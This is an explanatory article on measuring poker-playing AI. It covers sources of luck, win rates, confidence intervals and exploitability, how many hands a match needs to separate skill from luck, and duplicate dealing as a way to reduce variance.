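# Luck, sample size and variance reduction when AI systems are tested at poker and similar games

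## Where luck enters a poker hand, and what a win rate measures

Poker is a family of card games in which players bet on cards that their opponents cannot see. Computer scientists have used it for decades to test artificial intelligence because poker players, unlike chess players, must act on incomplete information. The best-known tests are matches against professionals. Claudico lost to a team of them in 2015, DeepStack won two-player matches in 2016, Libratus did the same in 2017, and Pluribus won at a six-player table in 2019. More recently, researchers have also tested language models at poker.

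Because the cards are random, the stronger player can lose, and can keep losing for a long time. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) point out in *AIVAT* that matches in which several professionals played for many days have sometimes ended without a statistically significant result. To get a clearer result, researchers can play more hands or score the hands in a way that removes some of the luck. Either way, they need to know where the luck comes from and what the final number should measure.

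### One hand, from blinds to showdown

The usual test game is heads-up no-limit hold'em, the two-player form of Texas hold'em in which a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes the rules AI researchers use. Each player starts with 20,000 chips. Before any cards are dealt, the dealer puts 50 chips into the pot (the small blind) and the other player puts in 100 (the big blind, or BB). Each player then receives two private cards, and the dealer acts first in the opening round of betting.

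A player can fold, which gives up the pot; call, which matches the opponent's wager; or raise, which matches it and adds more. When there is no wager to match, a call becomes a check and a raise becomes a bet. Three public cards follow (the flop), then a fourth (the turn), then a fifth (the river). A round of betting follows each of these deals, and the dealer acts second. If nobody has folded by the end, the players show their cards. Each player makes the best five-card hand they can from their two private cards and the five public ones, and the better hand takes the pot. The players then swap the dealer's role and start again.

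Suppose an agent (a program that plays the game) is the dealer and holds a king and a queen, while its opponent holds an eight and a seven. The agent raises to 250 chips and the opponent calls. The flop is king, seven, two, giving the agent a pair of kings and the opponent a pair of sevens. The agent bets 250 and the opponent calls, making the pot 1,000. The turn is a nine and both players check. Assuming the suits rule out a flush, only five of the 44 remaining cards (two sevens and three eights) would put the opponent ahead. The river is a seven. The opponent bets 500, the agent calls, and the opponent wins with three sevens. The agent has lost 1,000 chips despite playing sensibly.

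That is 10 BB, or 10,000 mbb, where one mbb is a thousandth of a big blind. Researchers quote win rates in mbb/hand. Moravčík and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a professional should aim for at least 50 mbb/hand. At that rate, a professional would need 200 hands to win back what this one unlucky river card lost. Poker players prefer big blinds per 100 hands, and 1 BB per 100 equals 10 mbb/hand. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, put strong professionals at around 5 BB per 100, which is also 50 mbb/hand. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 mbb/hand, because they lose 1,000 mbb as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, and are in each position half the time.

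After each hand, both stacks go back to 20,000 chips. Poker players call this variant Doyle's Game, after the professional Doyle Brunson, and researchers adopted it so that every hand is a fresh sample of the same game. If chips carried over, the agent above would start its next hand with 19,000 against 21,000, which is a slightly different game. The Pluribus experiments also reset stacks, to 100 BB. The reset does not make the hands perfectly independent, though. Brown and Sandholm (2019) concede in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that human players may change their strategy over the course of an experiment, but they assume independence, as the field generally does.

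Taking turns as dealer also matters. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) proved in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that the dealer has a significant advantage in limit hold'em, the version with fixed bet sizes, so an agent that always dealt would look better than it is.

### Four sources of randomness

Luck first enters through the private cards. There are 1,326 possible pairs, and the agent could have been dealt a weak one, such as a seven and a two. Luck enters again through the public cards, and in the example the last of these made the agent lose.

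The agent's own choices are random as well. A strong program computes probabilities, perhaps 70% bet and 30% check, and picks one at random according to them. If it checked the turn because of such a draw, a different draw might have led to a bet that made the player with the pair of sevens fold before the river. Moravčík and colleagues give the example of a good player whose rare bluffs happen to come at bad moments. Finally, luck enters through the opponent's choices, since a different opponent, or the same one on another day, might have folded on the flop.

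These sources of luck differ in how much the scorer of a match knows about them. The deck's probabilities are public, and anyone with access to the agent's program can find the agent's. Nobody knows a human's, because people cannot list their probabilities for every situation. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) therefore makes no correction at the decisions of an opponent whose strategy is unknown. AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, can remove much of the luck in the cards and in the agent's random choices, but not in the human's.

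### Why good play has to be random

A strategy is a player's probabilities of choosing each action in every situation the player can distinguish. A chess player loses nothing by always making the same move in a given position. When information is hidden, being predictable can make a player lose, and rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) shows that any fixed choice loses every round to an opponent who knows it, while choosing each option with probability one third guarantees an average score of zero.

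Kuhn poker, a three-card game, has the same logic and is closer to real poker. In the rules given by *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), two players put in one chip each, receive one card each from a jack, a queen and a king, and play a single round of betting. Suppose a player holds either the king or the jack, the opponent holds the queen, and a bet is one chip. If the player bets only with the king, the opponent can fold the queen every time, and the king wins only the chip the opponent has already put in. If the player always bets with the jack too, the opponent should always call, because a call risks one chip to win three and succeeds half the time.

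The solution is to bet the jack only some of the time. If the player always bets the king and bets the jack with probability *b*, the opponent's average gain from calling instead of folding is (3*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*) chips. This is zero when *b* is one third, so the opponent then does equally well by calling or folding. If the player always bet the jack, the opponent would do better by calling, and if the player never bet it, by folding.

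In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and most serious poker programs try to approximate one. Private cards already hide a good deal of information in poker, so a strategy does not always need extra randomness. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), a paper mainly about a chess variant with hidden pieces, notes that small poker endgames have near-optimal strategies without any randomness. Strategies for the full game still usually choose some actions at random, which adds noise to every match.

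### The statistics of a single match

The expected value of a bet or a hand is its average result over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. On the turn in the example above, the agent wins with 39 of the 44 remaining cards. With no further betting, its expected share of the 1,000-chip pot is about 886 chips, of which it contributed 500. An agent's true win rate is the same kind of average, taken over whole hands and all four sources of randomness. Researchers can't observe this rate directly, but they can estimate it from a match.

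One of DeepStack's matches shows how rough the estimate can be. Over 3,000 hands against the professional Dmitry Lesnoy, DeepStack lost 87 mbb/hand, or 261 BB. If it had won a single lost pot in which both players had all their chips at stake, its result would have improved by 400 BB and it would have finished ahead.

The per-hand standard deviation measures how widely the results of single hands typically spread around their mean. Bowling and colleagues cite about 5 BB for limit hold'em. In the Lesnoy match it was about 21 BB, calculated from the interval that Moravčík and colleagues published. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the average result. For independent hands, it equals the per-hand standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of hands. In the Lesnoy match it was about 384 mbb/hand, several times larger than any win rate a professional would hope for.

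A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the average to 1.96 above it. *PokerSkill* (2026), a study of language models playing full hands, follows this convention, as does most of this literature. If researchers repeated a match of fixed length many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true win rate. DeepStack lost chips to Lesnoy over 3,000 hands, but its interval ran from −840 to +666 mbb/hand, too wide to show whether its true win rate was positive. After a correction with AIVAT, the same hands gave +411, with an interval from 273 to 549, so DeepStack's true win rate against Lesnoy was very probably positive.

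Large pots are rare and account for much of the spread in results, so a short match that happens to miss them looks far more precise than it is. Gaia Freire played only 76 hands against DeepStack, yet the interval on the raw result was ±694 mbb/hand, narrower than Lesnoy's ±753 from 3,000 hands. The implied per-hand standard deviation is about 3 BB, so no pot anywhere near a full stack can have occurred in those 76 hands.

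A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the true win rate were zero. A two-tailed p-value includes both extreme wins and extreme losses, while a one-tailed p-value includes only results in the predicted direction and is half as large for results like these. The choice can determine whether a match counts as significant. When Pluribus played five professionals at a time, its corrected win rate was 47.7 mbb/hand with a standard error of 25.0. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test and reported p = 0.028, below the customary threshold of 0.05. The two-tailed value would be about 0.056, and the ordinary 95% interval extends slightly below zero. A one-tailed test is defensible when the question was always whether the program wins, but Moravčík and colleagues used a two-tailed test, so the two experiments applied somewhat different standards of significance.

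An unbiased estimator is a scoring rule whose average over all possible hands equals the true win rate. Raw chip winnings are unbiased. They remain so if we subtract 2,200 mbb whenever the agent receives a pair of aces and add 10 mbb otherwise, because aces come once in 221 hands and the adjustments cancel on average. Discarding every pot that the agent lost as the favourite would make the results less variable, but it would overstate the win rate however many hands the agent played. Burch and colleagues stress that unbiasedness also prevents players from raising their expected score by adapting their play to the scoring method.

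### What a win rate leaves out

Li and colleagues define the quantity to be estimated as the expected payoff of a fixed agent against fixed opponents, so it depends on who those opponents are. It does not rank the agent against all players, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, give such cycles as one reason tournament results are hard to interpret.

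A win rate also doesn't measure how badly an agent would do against an opponent built to beat it. The theoretical measure of that is exploitability, which is how much worse a strategy does than an equilibrium strategy when each faces the opponent that hurts it most. Heads-up no-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many to calculate exploitability exactly. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) instead found a lower bound that takes little computation. Their attacker can look up the program's action probabilities. It uses them to work out how likely the program is to hold each possible hand, then picks the action that would earn most if neither side bet again. Because this attacker plays legal poker, a perfect attacker could win at least as much on average.

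In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the margin in each match among the top three programs was less than 24 mbb/hand. Against the attacker, second-placed Slumbot lost about 4,020 mbb/hand and third-placed Act1 about 3,302, both more than four times what a player loses by folding every hand. The competition's winner did not take part in the test. Slumbot lost more to the attacker than Act1 did, even though it had beaten Act1 head to head.

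A failed attack proves less than a successful one, because the program may have weaknesses that the attack didn't find. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that used all the card information but considered only a few bet sizes. Their attacker, restricted to the same bet sizes, lost 536 mbb/hand to it, although a full calculation showed that a perfect attacker under that restriction would have won 90 mbb/hand. The attacker also lost to DeepStack, by at least 350 mbb/hand, which is encouraging for DeepStack but does not rule out weaknesses.

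In games other than poker, too, an agent's results can be a poor guide to how well it holds up against an opponent trained to beat it. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a study of competitive Pokémon, trained an opponent against the highest-rated agent in each of four settings, and each opponent ended up winning about 100% of the time. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, compared two agents for a digital card game that were close to even head to head. Opponents trained to beat them won 90% of games against one and 62% against the other, though the second agent's settings differed somewhat between the head-to-head games and these tests.

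Even a win rate against a near-perfect opponent does not show how easily others could exploit an agent. Against someone who picks rock, paper and scissors at random, "always rock" breaks even on average, just as perfect play does. Provost and colleagues say that their own benchmark, which tests agents against a fixed program close to equilibrium, penalises actions that a perfect player would never take, but not reasonable actions taken too often or too rarely. An agent can therefore lose very little on the benchmark and still be predictable enough for another opponent to beat it heavily.

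In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average as long as the players alternate seats. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, explain that this guarantee disappears with more players, and that it is not clear that playing an equilibrium would be wise. For Pluribus, which played at a table of six, they aimed instead to beat elite professionals consistently, so the evidence for its strength is its win rate against the particular people it played.

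## How many hands separate skill from luck

The organisers of a match can estimate in advance how many hands they will need from the smallest win rate they want to detect and a reasonable guess at the per-hand standard deviation, usually written σ (sigma). For two strong players of heads-up no-limit hold'em, the estimate is often around a million hands. Studies of human players, however, have found that skill outweighs luck after about a thousand hands. Both figures can be right because they concern different questions about different groups of players.

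### The sample-size formula

The half-width of a 95% confidence interval, meaning the distance from the average to either end, is 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96σ/√*n* for *n* hands. If the organisers want a half-width of δ (delta), they set this equal to δ and solve for *n*:

*n* = (*z*σ/δ)²

Here *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, and a typical σ for heads-up no-limit hold'em is 25 BB, or 25,000 mbb. A half-width of 50 mbb/hand, the win rate a professional hopes for, therefore requires (1.96 × 25,000 / 50)² = 980², or about 960,000 hands. Burch and colleagues report that four professionals took thirteen days to play 80,000 hands in the Claudico match. At that pace, 960,000 hands would take them more than five months.

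Even then, if the agent's true win rate is exactly 50 mbb/hand, the organisers have only a 50% chance of getting a significant result. The interval excludes zero only if the observed average is above 50, and half the time it will be below. This probability of getting a significant result when a real difference exists is called the power of the test.

Researchers commonly aim for 80%. A normally distributed average has an 80% chance of landing no more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value. To reach significance that often, the true win rate must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors above zero, which gives

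*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84)σ/δ)²

This is about twice the earlier number. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the number is 2.7 times the original.

| δ (mbb/hand) | Hands for a 95% half-width of δ, σ = 25 BB | Hands for 80% power at a true win rate of δ, σ = 25 BB | The same power, σ = 12.5 BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9,600 | 19,600 | 4,900 |
| 150 | 107,000 | 218,000 | 55,000 |
| 50 | 960,000 | 1.96 million | 490,000 |
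| 20 | 6.0 million | 12.3 million | 3.1 million |

Large edges are easy to confirm. DeepStack won 492 mbb/hand from its whole pool of professionals over 44,852 hands, which put its raw result about four standard errors above zero. Small edges take far more hands to confirm, because halving the edge δ quadruples the number needed. Halving the standard deviation σ cuts that number to a quarter, which is why researchers have put so much work into scoring methods that remove luck.

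When a match is too short, the results that reach significance also overstate the agent's win rate. Over 100,000 hands the standard error is 79 mbb/hand, so an agent has to average at least 155 mbb/hand to show a significant win. If its true win rate is 50 mbb/hand, this happens only about 9% of the time, and the measured win rate is then at least three times the true one.

Comparing two agents by their separate results against a common opponent takes twice as many hands per agent as the table shows, because both averages are uncertain and the difference between them has twice the variance of either one. All these figures assume that the organisers fix the length of the match beforehand. If they keep checking the result and stop once it looks significant, they are more likely to mistake luck for skill.

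### What determines the standard deviation

The guess at σ matters as much as the choice of δ, and σ differs a great deal between formats. Big pots account for most of σ because variance is an average of squared deviations. A single 200 BB loss adds as much to the sum of squared deviations as 400 hands that each win or lose 10 BB.

In limit hold'em, with the usual cap of four bets per round, a heads-up player can lose at most 24 BB in a hand. White and Bowling, in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, put the standard deviation at around $6 in a $1/$2 limit game. The big blind in such a game is normally $1, so this is about 6 BB, close to the 5 BB that Bowling and colleagues cite. White and Bowling say a precision of $0.05, or 50 mbb/hand, would take more than fifty thousand hands, and the formula gives 55,000.

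In no-limit research matches, only the 200 BB stacks limit how much a player can lose in a hand. Burch and colleagues measured a σ of about 26 BB in each of two pairings of programs, over a million hands each. DeepStack's raw result against all its professionals had an interval of ±220 mbb/hand, which implies a σ of about 24 BB. Shallower stacks should lower σ because they cap the largest losses, but cutting the stacks to 100 BB would probably not halve it, because most pots never get that big.

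The number of players matters too. A heads-up player posts a blind in every hand. At a table of six, a player posts one in only two of every six hands and can fold weak cards in the others without losing anything, so many results are exactly zero. *Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) analysed online no-limit games with an average of 5.9 players per hand. The best players in its simulations won 21.2 BB per 100 hands more than the worst, and were ahead 75% of the time after 1,471 hands. If the difference between them was roughly normal, its standard deviation was about 12 BB per hand, or about 8.5 BB for each player. Stacks and opponents also differed from those in the research matches, so table size may not explain the whole gap between 8.5 and 25.

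| Format | Per-hand standard deviation | Hands for a 95% half-width of 50 mbb/hand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads-up limit | about 6 BB | 55,000 | White and Bowling |
| No-limit, about six players, online | about 8.5 BB | 111,000 | calculated from Potter van Loon and colleagues |
| Heads-up no-limit, 200 BB stacks, DeepStack against professionals | about 24 BB | 885,000 | calculated from Burch and colleagues |
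| Heads-up no-limit, 200 BB stacks, programs | about 26 BB | 1.04 million | Burch and colleagues |

Style of play can change σ even when the rules stay the same. In *Distinguishing Luck from Skill through Statistical Simulation*, Guo, Khuu and colleagues (2019) had simple programs play heads-up hands with 200 BB stacks, with the same number of hands for every pairing. The standard error of the average reached 327 chips, or 3.3 BB per hand, when two "loose" programs, which bet readily, played each other. The standard error was only about one chip when a "tight" program, which bets less readily, played a ready-made routine called Tommy. These programs are crude, and σ is unlikely to vary nearly as much across matches between strong players.

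However, σ differed noticeably between DeepStack's opponents. Among the professionals who finished their 3,000 hands, the published intervals imply a σ of 16 BB for Martin Sturc and 28 BB for Muskan Sethi. To reach a half-width of 50 mbb/hand, DeepStack would need about 390,000 hands against Sturc and 1.2 million against Sethi. Organisers who take σ from a different pairing can therefore misjudge how many hands they need by a factor of three.

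### Rare pots and short matches

They could instead estimate σ from the match itself, but in a short match the estimate can be far too low. Suppose σ is 25 BB, and in one hand out of 100 somebody loses a full 200 BB stack. Those hands contribute 200²/100 = 400 to a total variance of 625, or 64% of it. In a match of 76 hands, the length of Gaia Freire's match against DeepStack, the chance of no such pot is 47%. The measured σ would then be about 15 BB, and the confidence interval would be 40% too narrow.

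Using the standard deviation of 24 BB per hand from all of DeepStack's opponents would widen the interval on Freire's raw result from ±694 to about ±5,400 mbb/hand. The wider interval is probably a better guide to how little anyone can learn from 76 hands of raw results.

This problem is smaller in longer matches. Over 3,000 hands, the same assumption gives about 30 full-stack pots, and the actual number would usually fall between 19 and 41. The measured σ would then range from 22 to 28 BB even if the players behaved the same way. Some of the variation among DeepStack's opponents may be noise of this kind, although Sturc's 16 BB looks too low for that.

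The usual interval also relies on the average being close to normally distributed. The central limit theorem guarantees this for long enough matches, but the required length grows when rare results are very large, and grows further when they mostly go in one direction. Take an agent that wins 0.6 BB in 299 hands out of 300 and loses 200 BB in the remaining one. Its true win rate is about −69 mbb/hand. Over 300 hands, there is a 37% chance that it never has the big loss, in which case the interval shrinks to a single point at 600 mbb/hand. The 95% interval therefore misses the true win rate at least 37% of the time.

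This example is extreme, but an agent that plays well except for a rare, large blunder has a distribution of results with the same shape. Resampling the observed hands, a common way to avoid assuming normality, would not help, because those hands don't include the blunder. The best protection is a longer match or, failing that, a σ estimated from a much larger set of hands between similar players.

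### When skill overtakes luck among human players

In many countries the law treats games of chance more strictly than games of skill, so courts have had to decide whether luck or skill predominates in poker. People generally agree that luck decides a single hand and skill decides results over the long run, so researchers who study human players have usually tried to find the number of hands at which skill becomes the larger influence.

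Potter van Loon and colleagues had the most data. They bought records of 76.9 million no-limit hands played for money on a large poker site between October 2009 and September 2010. The records gave them 456 million results, one for each player in each hand, from more than 600,000 players. They added back the site's commission so that it would not affect the comparison.

They then took everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months and ranked them by win rate divided by its standard error, which gives less weight to a good run over a few hands. They drew a random sample of the hands that the top 1% played in the following six months, did the same for the bottom 1%, and checked which group had won more in its sample. They repeated this 25,000 times for each sample size.

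The threshold comes from a model in which skill decides the winner with probability π and a coin flip decides it otherwise. The better player then finishes ahead with probability π + (1 − π)/2. Skill predominates when π is above one half, meaning the better player is ahead more than 75% of the time. The top 1% reached this point after 1,471 hands. They were behind 43% of the time after 100 hands and 4% of the time after 10,000.

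The threshold depends heavily on which players are compared. It rose to 6,512 hands when the comparison used the top and bottom 10% instead of the top and bottom 1%. Ranking players by plain win rate gave 2,139 hands for the 1% groups and 7,293 for the 10% groups. Potter van Loon and colleagues consider their approach conservative because the good and bad players mostly sat at different tables, and they would expect skill to show sooner in direct play. But they acknowledge that the threshold may be too low because drawing hands at random ignores any dependence between one hand and the next.

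In their regressions, a player's win rate in the first six months explained only 2.2% of the variation in win rates in the next six. When they pooled the players into 100 groups by earlier performance, the share rose to 66.7%, because each group had about two million hands in the first period, enough for most of the luck to average out.

Fiedler and Rock (2009), in *Quantifying Skill in Games*, had already named such a threshold the critical repetition frequency. The idea is that luck averages out as play continues while the effect of skill accumulates. In a simple version of the arithmetic, a player with a win rate of δ expects to win *n*δ over *n* hands, while the typical size of luck is σ√*n*. The two are equal when *n* = (σ/δ)², which is the sample-size formula with *z* = 1.

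Fiedler and Rock concluded from data on 51,761 players that poker is a game of skill, but only for that sample. *Measuring skill and chance in games* (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2020) gives Fiedler and Rock's threshold as about 750 hands. *Skill in Poker*, a University of Hamburg page about Fiedler and Rock's project, states that the threshold would be much higher for players closer together in skill. It also treats the choice of a legal cut-off as a question of values that only a court or legislature can settle.

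In 2008, DeDonno and Detterman had students play hundreds of hands of Texas hold'em and taught some of them strategy. Those students did better than the control group. Because the experimenters supplied the instruction themselves, this is good evidence that knowing more about strategy improves results, at least for students in a laboratory. The experiment is little help in estimating how many hands it would take to tell which of two experts is better.

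Small experiments can also miss a real difference. Scientific American's *Knowing When To Fold `Em* describes a German study of 300 players, half of them self-described experts, who each played 60 hands at tables of six with prearranged deals. The experts won no more on average than the others, and the researchers concluded that luck was the key factor. If results varied as much as in the online games, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would have been roughly 25 BB per 100 hands. That is more than the gap between the best and worst 1% of players in the online data, so the study could easily have missed a large advantage. The prearranged deals could make the true margin larger or smaller.

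### Tournaments and other games

Tournament results are even harder to interpret, because most of the prize money goes to a few players. Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, studied all 57 events of the 2010 World Series of Poker. Before looking at the results, they used published rankings and earlier winnings to identify 720 highly skilled players among the 32,496 entrants. On average, these players earned a 30.5% return on their entry fees, while the other entrants lost 15.6%.

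The gap that Levitt and Miles call highly significant seems less certain from their own figures. Prize money among the 720 skilled players had a standard deviation of about $287,000, while entry fees averaged about $49,000. If the players' results were independent, the standard error of the 30.5% return was roughly 22 percentage points, and the gap between the groups was only about two standard errors. Much of the gap also came from a single tournament, the Main Event. Without it, the skilled players made 9.8% and the rest lost 13.8%.

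Levitt and Miles also compared skilled players with other players in pairs, which reduces the influence of a few huge prizes. The skilled player finished higher in 54.9% of the pairs they could rank. For comparison, baseball teams that had reached the previous season's playoffs won 55.7% of their games against teams that had not.

Duersch and colleagues used win probabilities to compare poker with other games. They rated every player with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. In a game of pure chance, all players should have nearly the same rating. The more the ratings spread out, the more skill matters among the people who play.

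When the rating system was fitted separately to each game, the standard deviation of the ratings was 172 points for chess, 219 for tennis, 25 for backgammon and 23 for two-player poker. A poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent would win 53.3% of matches, while a chess player with the same relative advantage would score 72.9%.

To decide whether skill predominates in a game, Duersch and colleagues compared it with "50%-chess", in which they replaced a random half of chess results with coin flips. Ratings in 50%-chess had a standard deviation of 45. Poker's was well below that, so skill did not predominate in poker by this test. They had to replace about three-quarters of the chess results before the ratings were as close together as in poker.

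They also calculated how many matches the better player needs for a 75% chance of winning more than half of them. The answer was 105 for two-player poker and three for chess. The sample-size formula gives almost the same figure for poker, using a standard deviation of about 0.5 for a win-or-lose result, an edge of 0.033 over an even chance, and a *z* of 0.67 for a 75% chance. Each match was a complete small tournament, so 105 matches is far more than 105 hands.

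This is compatible with the finding that skill dominates poker after about 1,500 hands. Duersch and colleagues judged the effect of skill by single tournaments, while Potter van Loon and colleagues looked for the length of play at which it passes a threshold. Duersch and colleagues also found a statistically significant effect of skill in poker, and they point out that professionals can live off a small edge by playing a great many matches and seeking out weak opponents.

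Their measure also depends on which players are in the data. Go's ratings had a spread of 279 points, wider than that of chess. The Go games came from a public website and the chess games from a database of recorded matches, so a different mix of players could account for at least part of the difference.

### From a thousand hands to a million

The online threshold of 1,471 hands and the figure of 960,000 hands for a heads-up match come from the same formula with different inputs. The win rates of the top and bottom 1% of online players differed by 212 mbb/hand, and the difference between their results had a standard deviation of about 12 BB per hand. The online threshold required only a 75% chance that the better player would be ahead, so *z* was 0.67.

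| Cumulative change | Hands needed |
|---|---|
| Top 1% against bottom 1% online, 75% chance of being ahead | 1,471 |
| The edge falls from 212 to 50 mbb/hand | about 26,000 |
| The standard deviation rises from 12 to 25 BB | about 114,000 |
| The test becomes a 95% interval with a half-width equal to the edge | about 960,000 |
| The test also has 80% power | about 1.96 million |

The smaller edge multiplies the number of hands needed by 18, the larger standard deviation by about 4, and the stricter test by about 8. The last row then doubles the result. A threshold of a thousand hands is therefore of very little use to organisers deciding how long two experts have to play.

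The closest matches between programs, such as those among the top three in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, require even more hands. With a σ of 25 BB and no variance reduction, it takes more than four million hands to reach a half-width of 24 mbb/hand, which is still larger than any of the margins in those matches. Programs can play that many hands against each other, but a team of professionals would need almost two years at the pace of the Claudico match.

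## Duplicate play: dealing the same cards to both sides

The simplest way to remove some of the luck from a match is to deal the same cards twice, with the two sides swapping hands the second time.

### From bridge to poker

The format comes from duplicate bridge. Bridge is a game for two partnerships, and a partnership that keeps getting aces will usually win. In a team match, a team of four therefore splits up. One pair sits North–South at one table, and their teammates sit East–West at another table with the same deal, so the team plays both sides of the deal but no player plays it twice. If the North–South cards are strong, each team holds them once, and the score depends on which team did more with them.

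A poker program can play both sides of a deal itself, so it doesn't need a teammate. The organiser fixes the order of the deck for every hand, and the two programs play the match. The organiser then wipes both programs' memories and deals the same decks again with the seats exchanged. Each program gets the private cards and the position that its opponent had before, and the public cards come in the same order. A program's score for a deal is the average of its two results.

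In the earlier hand, the agent held a king and queen and lost 1,000 chips to an eight and a seven. In the replay, the agent holds the eight and the seven. If the opponent plays the king and queen exactly as the agent did, the agent wins 1,000 chips and its average is zero, which is fair because neither side outplayed the other.

### How much pairing saves

Call the agent's results in the two plays *X*₁ and *X*₂. Suppose each has standard deviation σ, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between them, which runs from −1 to 1. The variance of their average is

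Var[(*X*₁ + *X*₂)/2] = ¼(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) = (σ²/2)(1 + ρ)

For two unrelated hands, ρ is zero, so the variance of their average is σ²/2. In duplicate play, good cards in one play mean bad cards in the other, which usually makes ρ negative and lowers the variance further. Statisticians call such deliberately opposed samples antithetic variates (Davidson, Archibald and Bowling, *Baseline*, 2013).

With ρ = −0.5, the variance of the average is σ²/4, half of what two unrelated hands would give. If σ is 25 BB, the standard deviation of a pair's average is 12.5 BB instead of 17.7. A 95% confidence interval with a half-width of 50 mbb/hand requires (1.96 × 12,500 / 50)², or about 240,000 pairs, which is 480,000 hands compared with 960,000 without duplication.

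To get this benefit, the analyst has to treat each pair as a single observation. The usual standard error, σ/√*n*, assumes independent results, and the two halves of a pair are not independent. Applying that formula to all 480,000 hands would give the same average but a half-width of 71 mbb/hand instead of 50, because it would ignore the variance reduction from the second deal.

The variance ratio is the variance of the raw results divided by the variance after the correction, and it is also the factor by which the number of hands needed falls. For duplicate play, it equals 1/(1 + ρ). Davidson (2014), in *The Baseline Approach to Agent Evaluation*, measured how far duplication reduced the standard error in real matches, and the other columns below follow from those measurements.

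| Match | Reduction in standard error | Implied ρ | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit, leading programs, 2013 | 57–67% | −0.82 to −0.89 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| No-limit, leading programs, 2013 | 15–23% | −0.28 to −0.40 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| No-limit, pairs of professionals against a program | 24–25% | about −0.44 | about 1.8 |

Duplicate play greatly reduces the number of hands needed in limit hold'em. A match that needed 55,000 hands would need only 6,000 to 10,000. The reduction is modest in no-limit, where 960,000 hands would become roughly 580,000 to 690,000, using the ratios for programs. The no-limit figures cover only what duplication adds after another correction, which replaces the result of each all-in hand with its expected value given the players' cards.

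### What duplication leaves in

If two copies of a program that never randomises play each other, the two results in every pair sum to exactly zero, and ρ is −1. This no longer holds if the program chooses some actions at random. A copy may bluff in one play and give up in the other, with the same cards and the same opponent, and the pair then has a net profit or loss that has nothing to do with skill.

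The two plays also stop being comparable when the betting differs. Suppose that in the replay of the king-queen hand, the opponent bets the turn instead of checking. The agent, holding a pair of sevens, folds and loses the 500 chips it has already put in. Because it folded, it can't win back the 1,000 chips that the river seven cost it in the other seat. The agent averages −750 chips for the deal, even though it played sensibly both times.

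Differences in pot size between the two plays of a hand probably explain most of the gap between limit and no-limit in how much duplication reduces variance. In limit hold'em, the fixed bets keep the two pots fairly close in size. In no-limit, an agent can lose 200 big blinds in one play and win 5 in the other because a player folded early. A few very large pots account for much of the variance, and duplication cancels them only if both plays produce one.

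Duplication also works better when the players have similar styles. In Davidson's limit data, the average reduction in standard error was about 15 percentage points greater among the leading programs than across the whole field. In the 2011 no-limit matches that Davidson and colleagues studied, the reduction ranged from 2% to 33%.

### Playing against people

A person who sees the same cards again will remember what the opponent held and which cards came next, so duplicate play against a program takes two people. One plays the program while a partner plays another copy of it, with the private cards exchanged. They play at the same time in separate rooms so that neither can tell the other what is coming.

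In 2007, the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami played limit hold'em in this way against Polaris, a group of programs from the University of Alberta. Laak won $2,670 and Eslami lost $2,275, so the humans finished $395 ahead over 1,995 pairs of hands. Laak's winnings alone would have been misleading. He won $1,570 in the second session, but Card Player reported that he had been getting great cards, the same ones that Polaris held against Eslami. Eslami lost $2,495 in that session, so Polaris won it by $925.

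The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports no statistically significant difference between the teams. When a technical fault spoiled a hand, the organisers removed it from both sides, which kept the pairs intact. They also threw out a hand in which Laak folded a king and a nine by accident. A rule that cancels human slips favours the humans, although one hand hardly matters.

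Luck cancelled out even more clearly in the 2008 rematch. Mark Newhouse won $251,500 from Polaris in 500 hands, while his partner IJay Palansky lost $307,500 with the opposite cards. With bets of $1,000 and $2,000, Newhouse won about 250 small bets and Palansky lost about 310 (a small bet is the lower of the two fixed bet sizes, and here equals one BB). Together, the pair lost only 56 small bets.

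*Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* (Harris, 2008) gives the final score as three match wins for Polaris, two for the humans and one draw. A match counted as a draw if the difference was less than 25 small bets. With a per-hand standard deviation of 6 BB and the variance ratios from the limit programs above, the standard error of a match total would be about 60 to 80 small bets. Two equally skilled teams would then draw only a quarter to a third of their matches, and luck would decide the rest.

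Adding up the totals on the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* page gives Polaris a lead of 195 small bets over the six matches. By the same estimate, that lead is between 1 and 1.3 standard errors, which is too small to establish that Polaris was the better player in 2008, though it may well have been.

Splitting the cards between two people also makes the result a team score. In a 1,000-hand no-limit match that Davidson analysed, two professionals lost 779 mbb/hand as a team to a program. The 95% interval on the raw result was ±826, and scoring the hands in pairs narrowed it to about ±618, which made the loss significant. But one professional roughly broke even, while the other lost 1,598 mbb/hand. Davidson calls the team score misleading and blames the loss on the second player.

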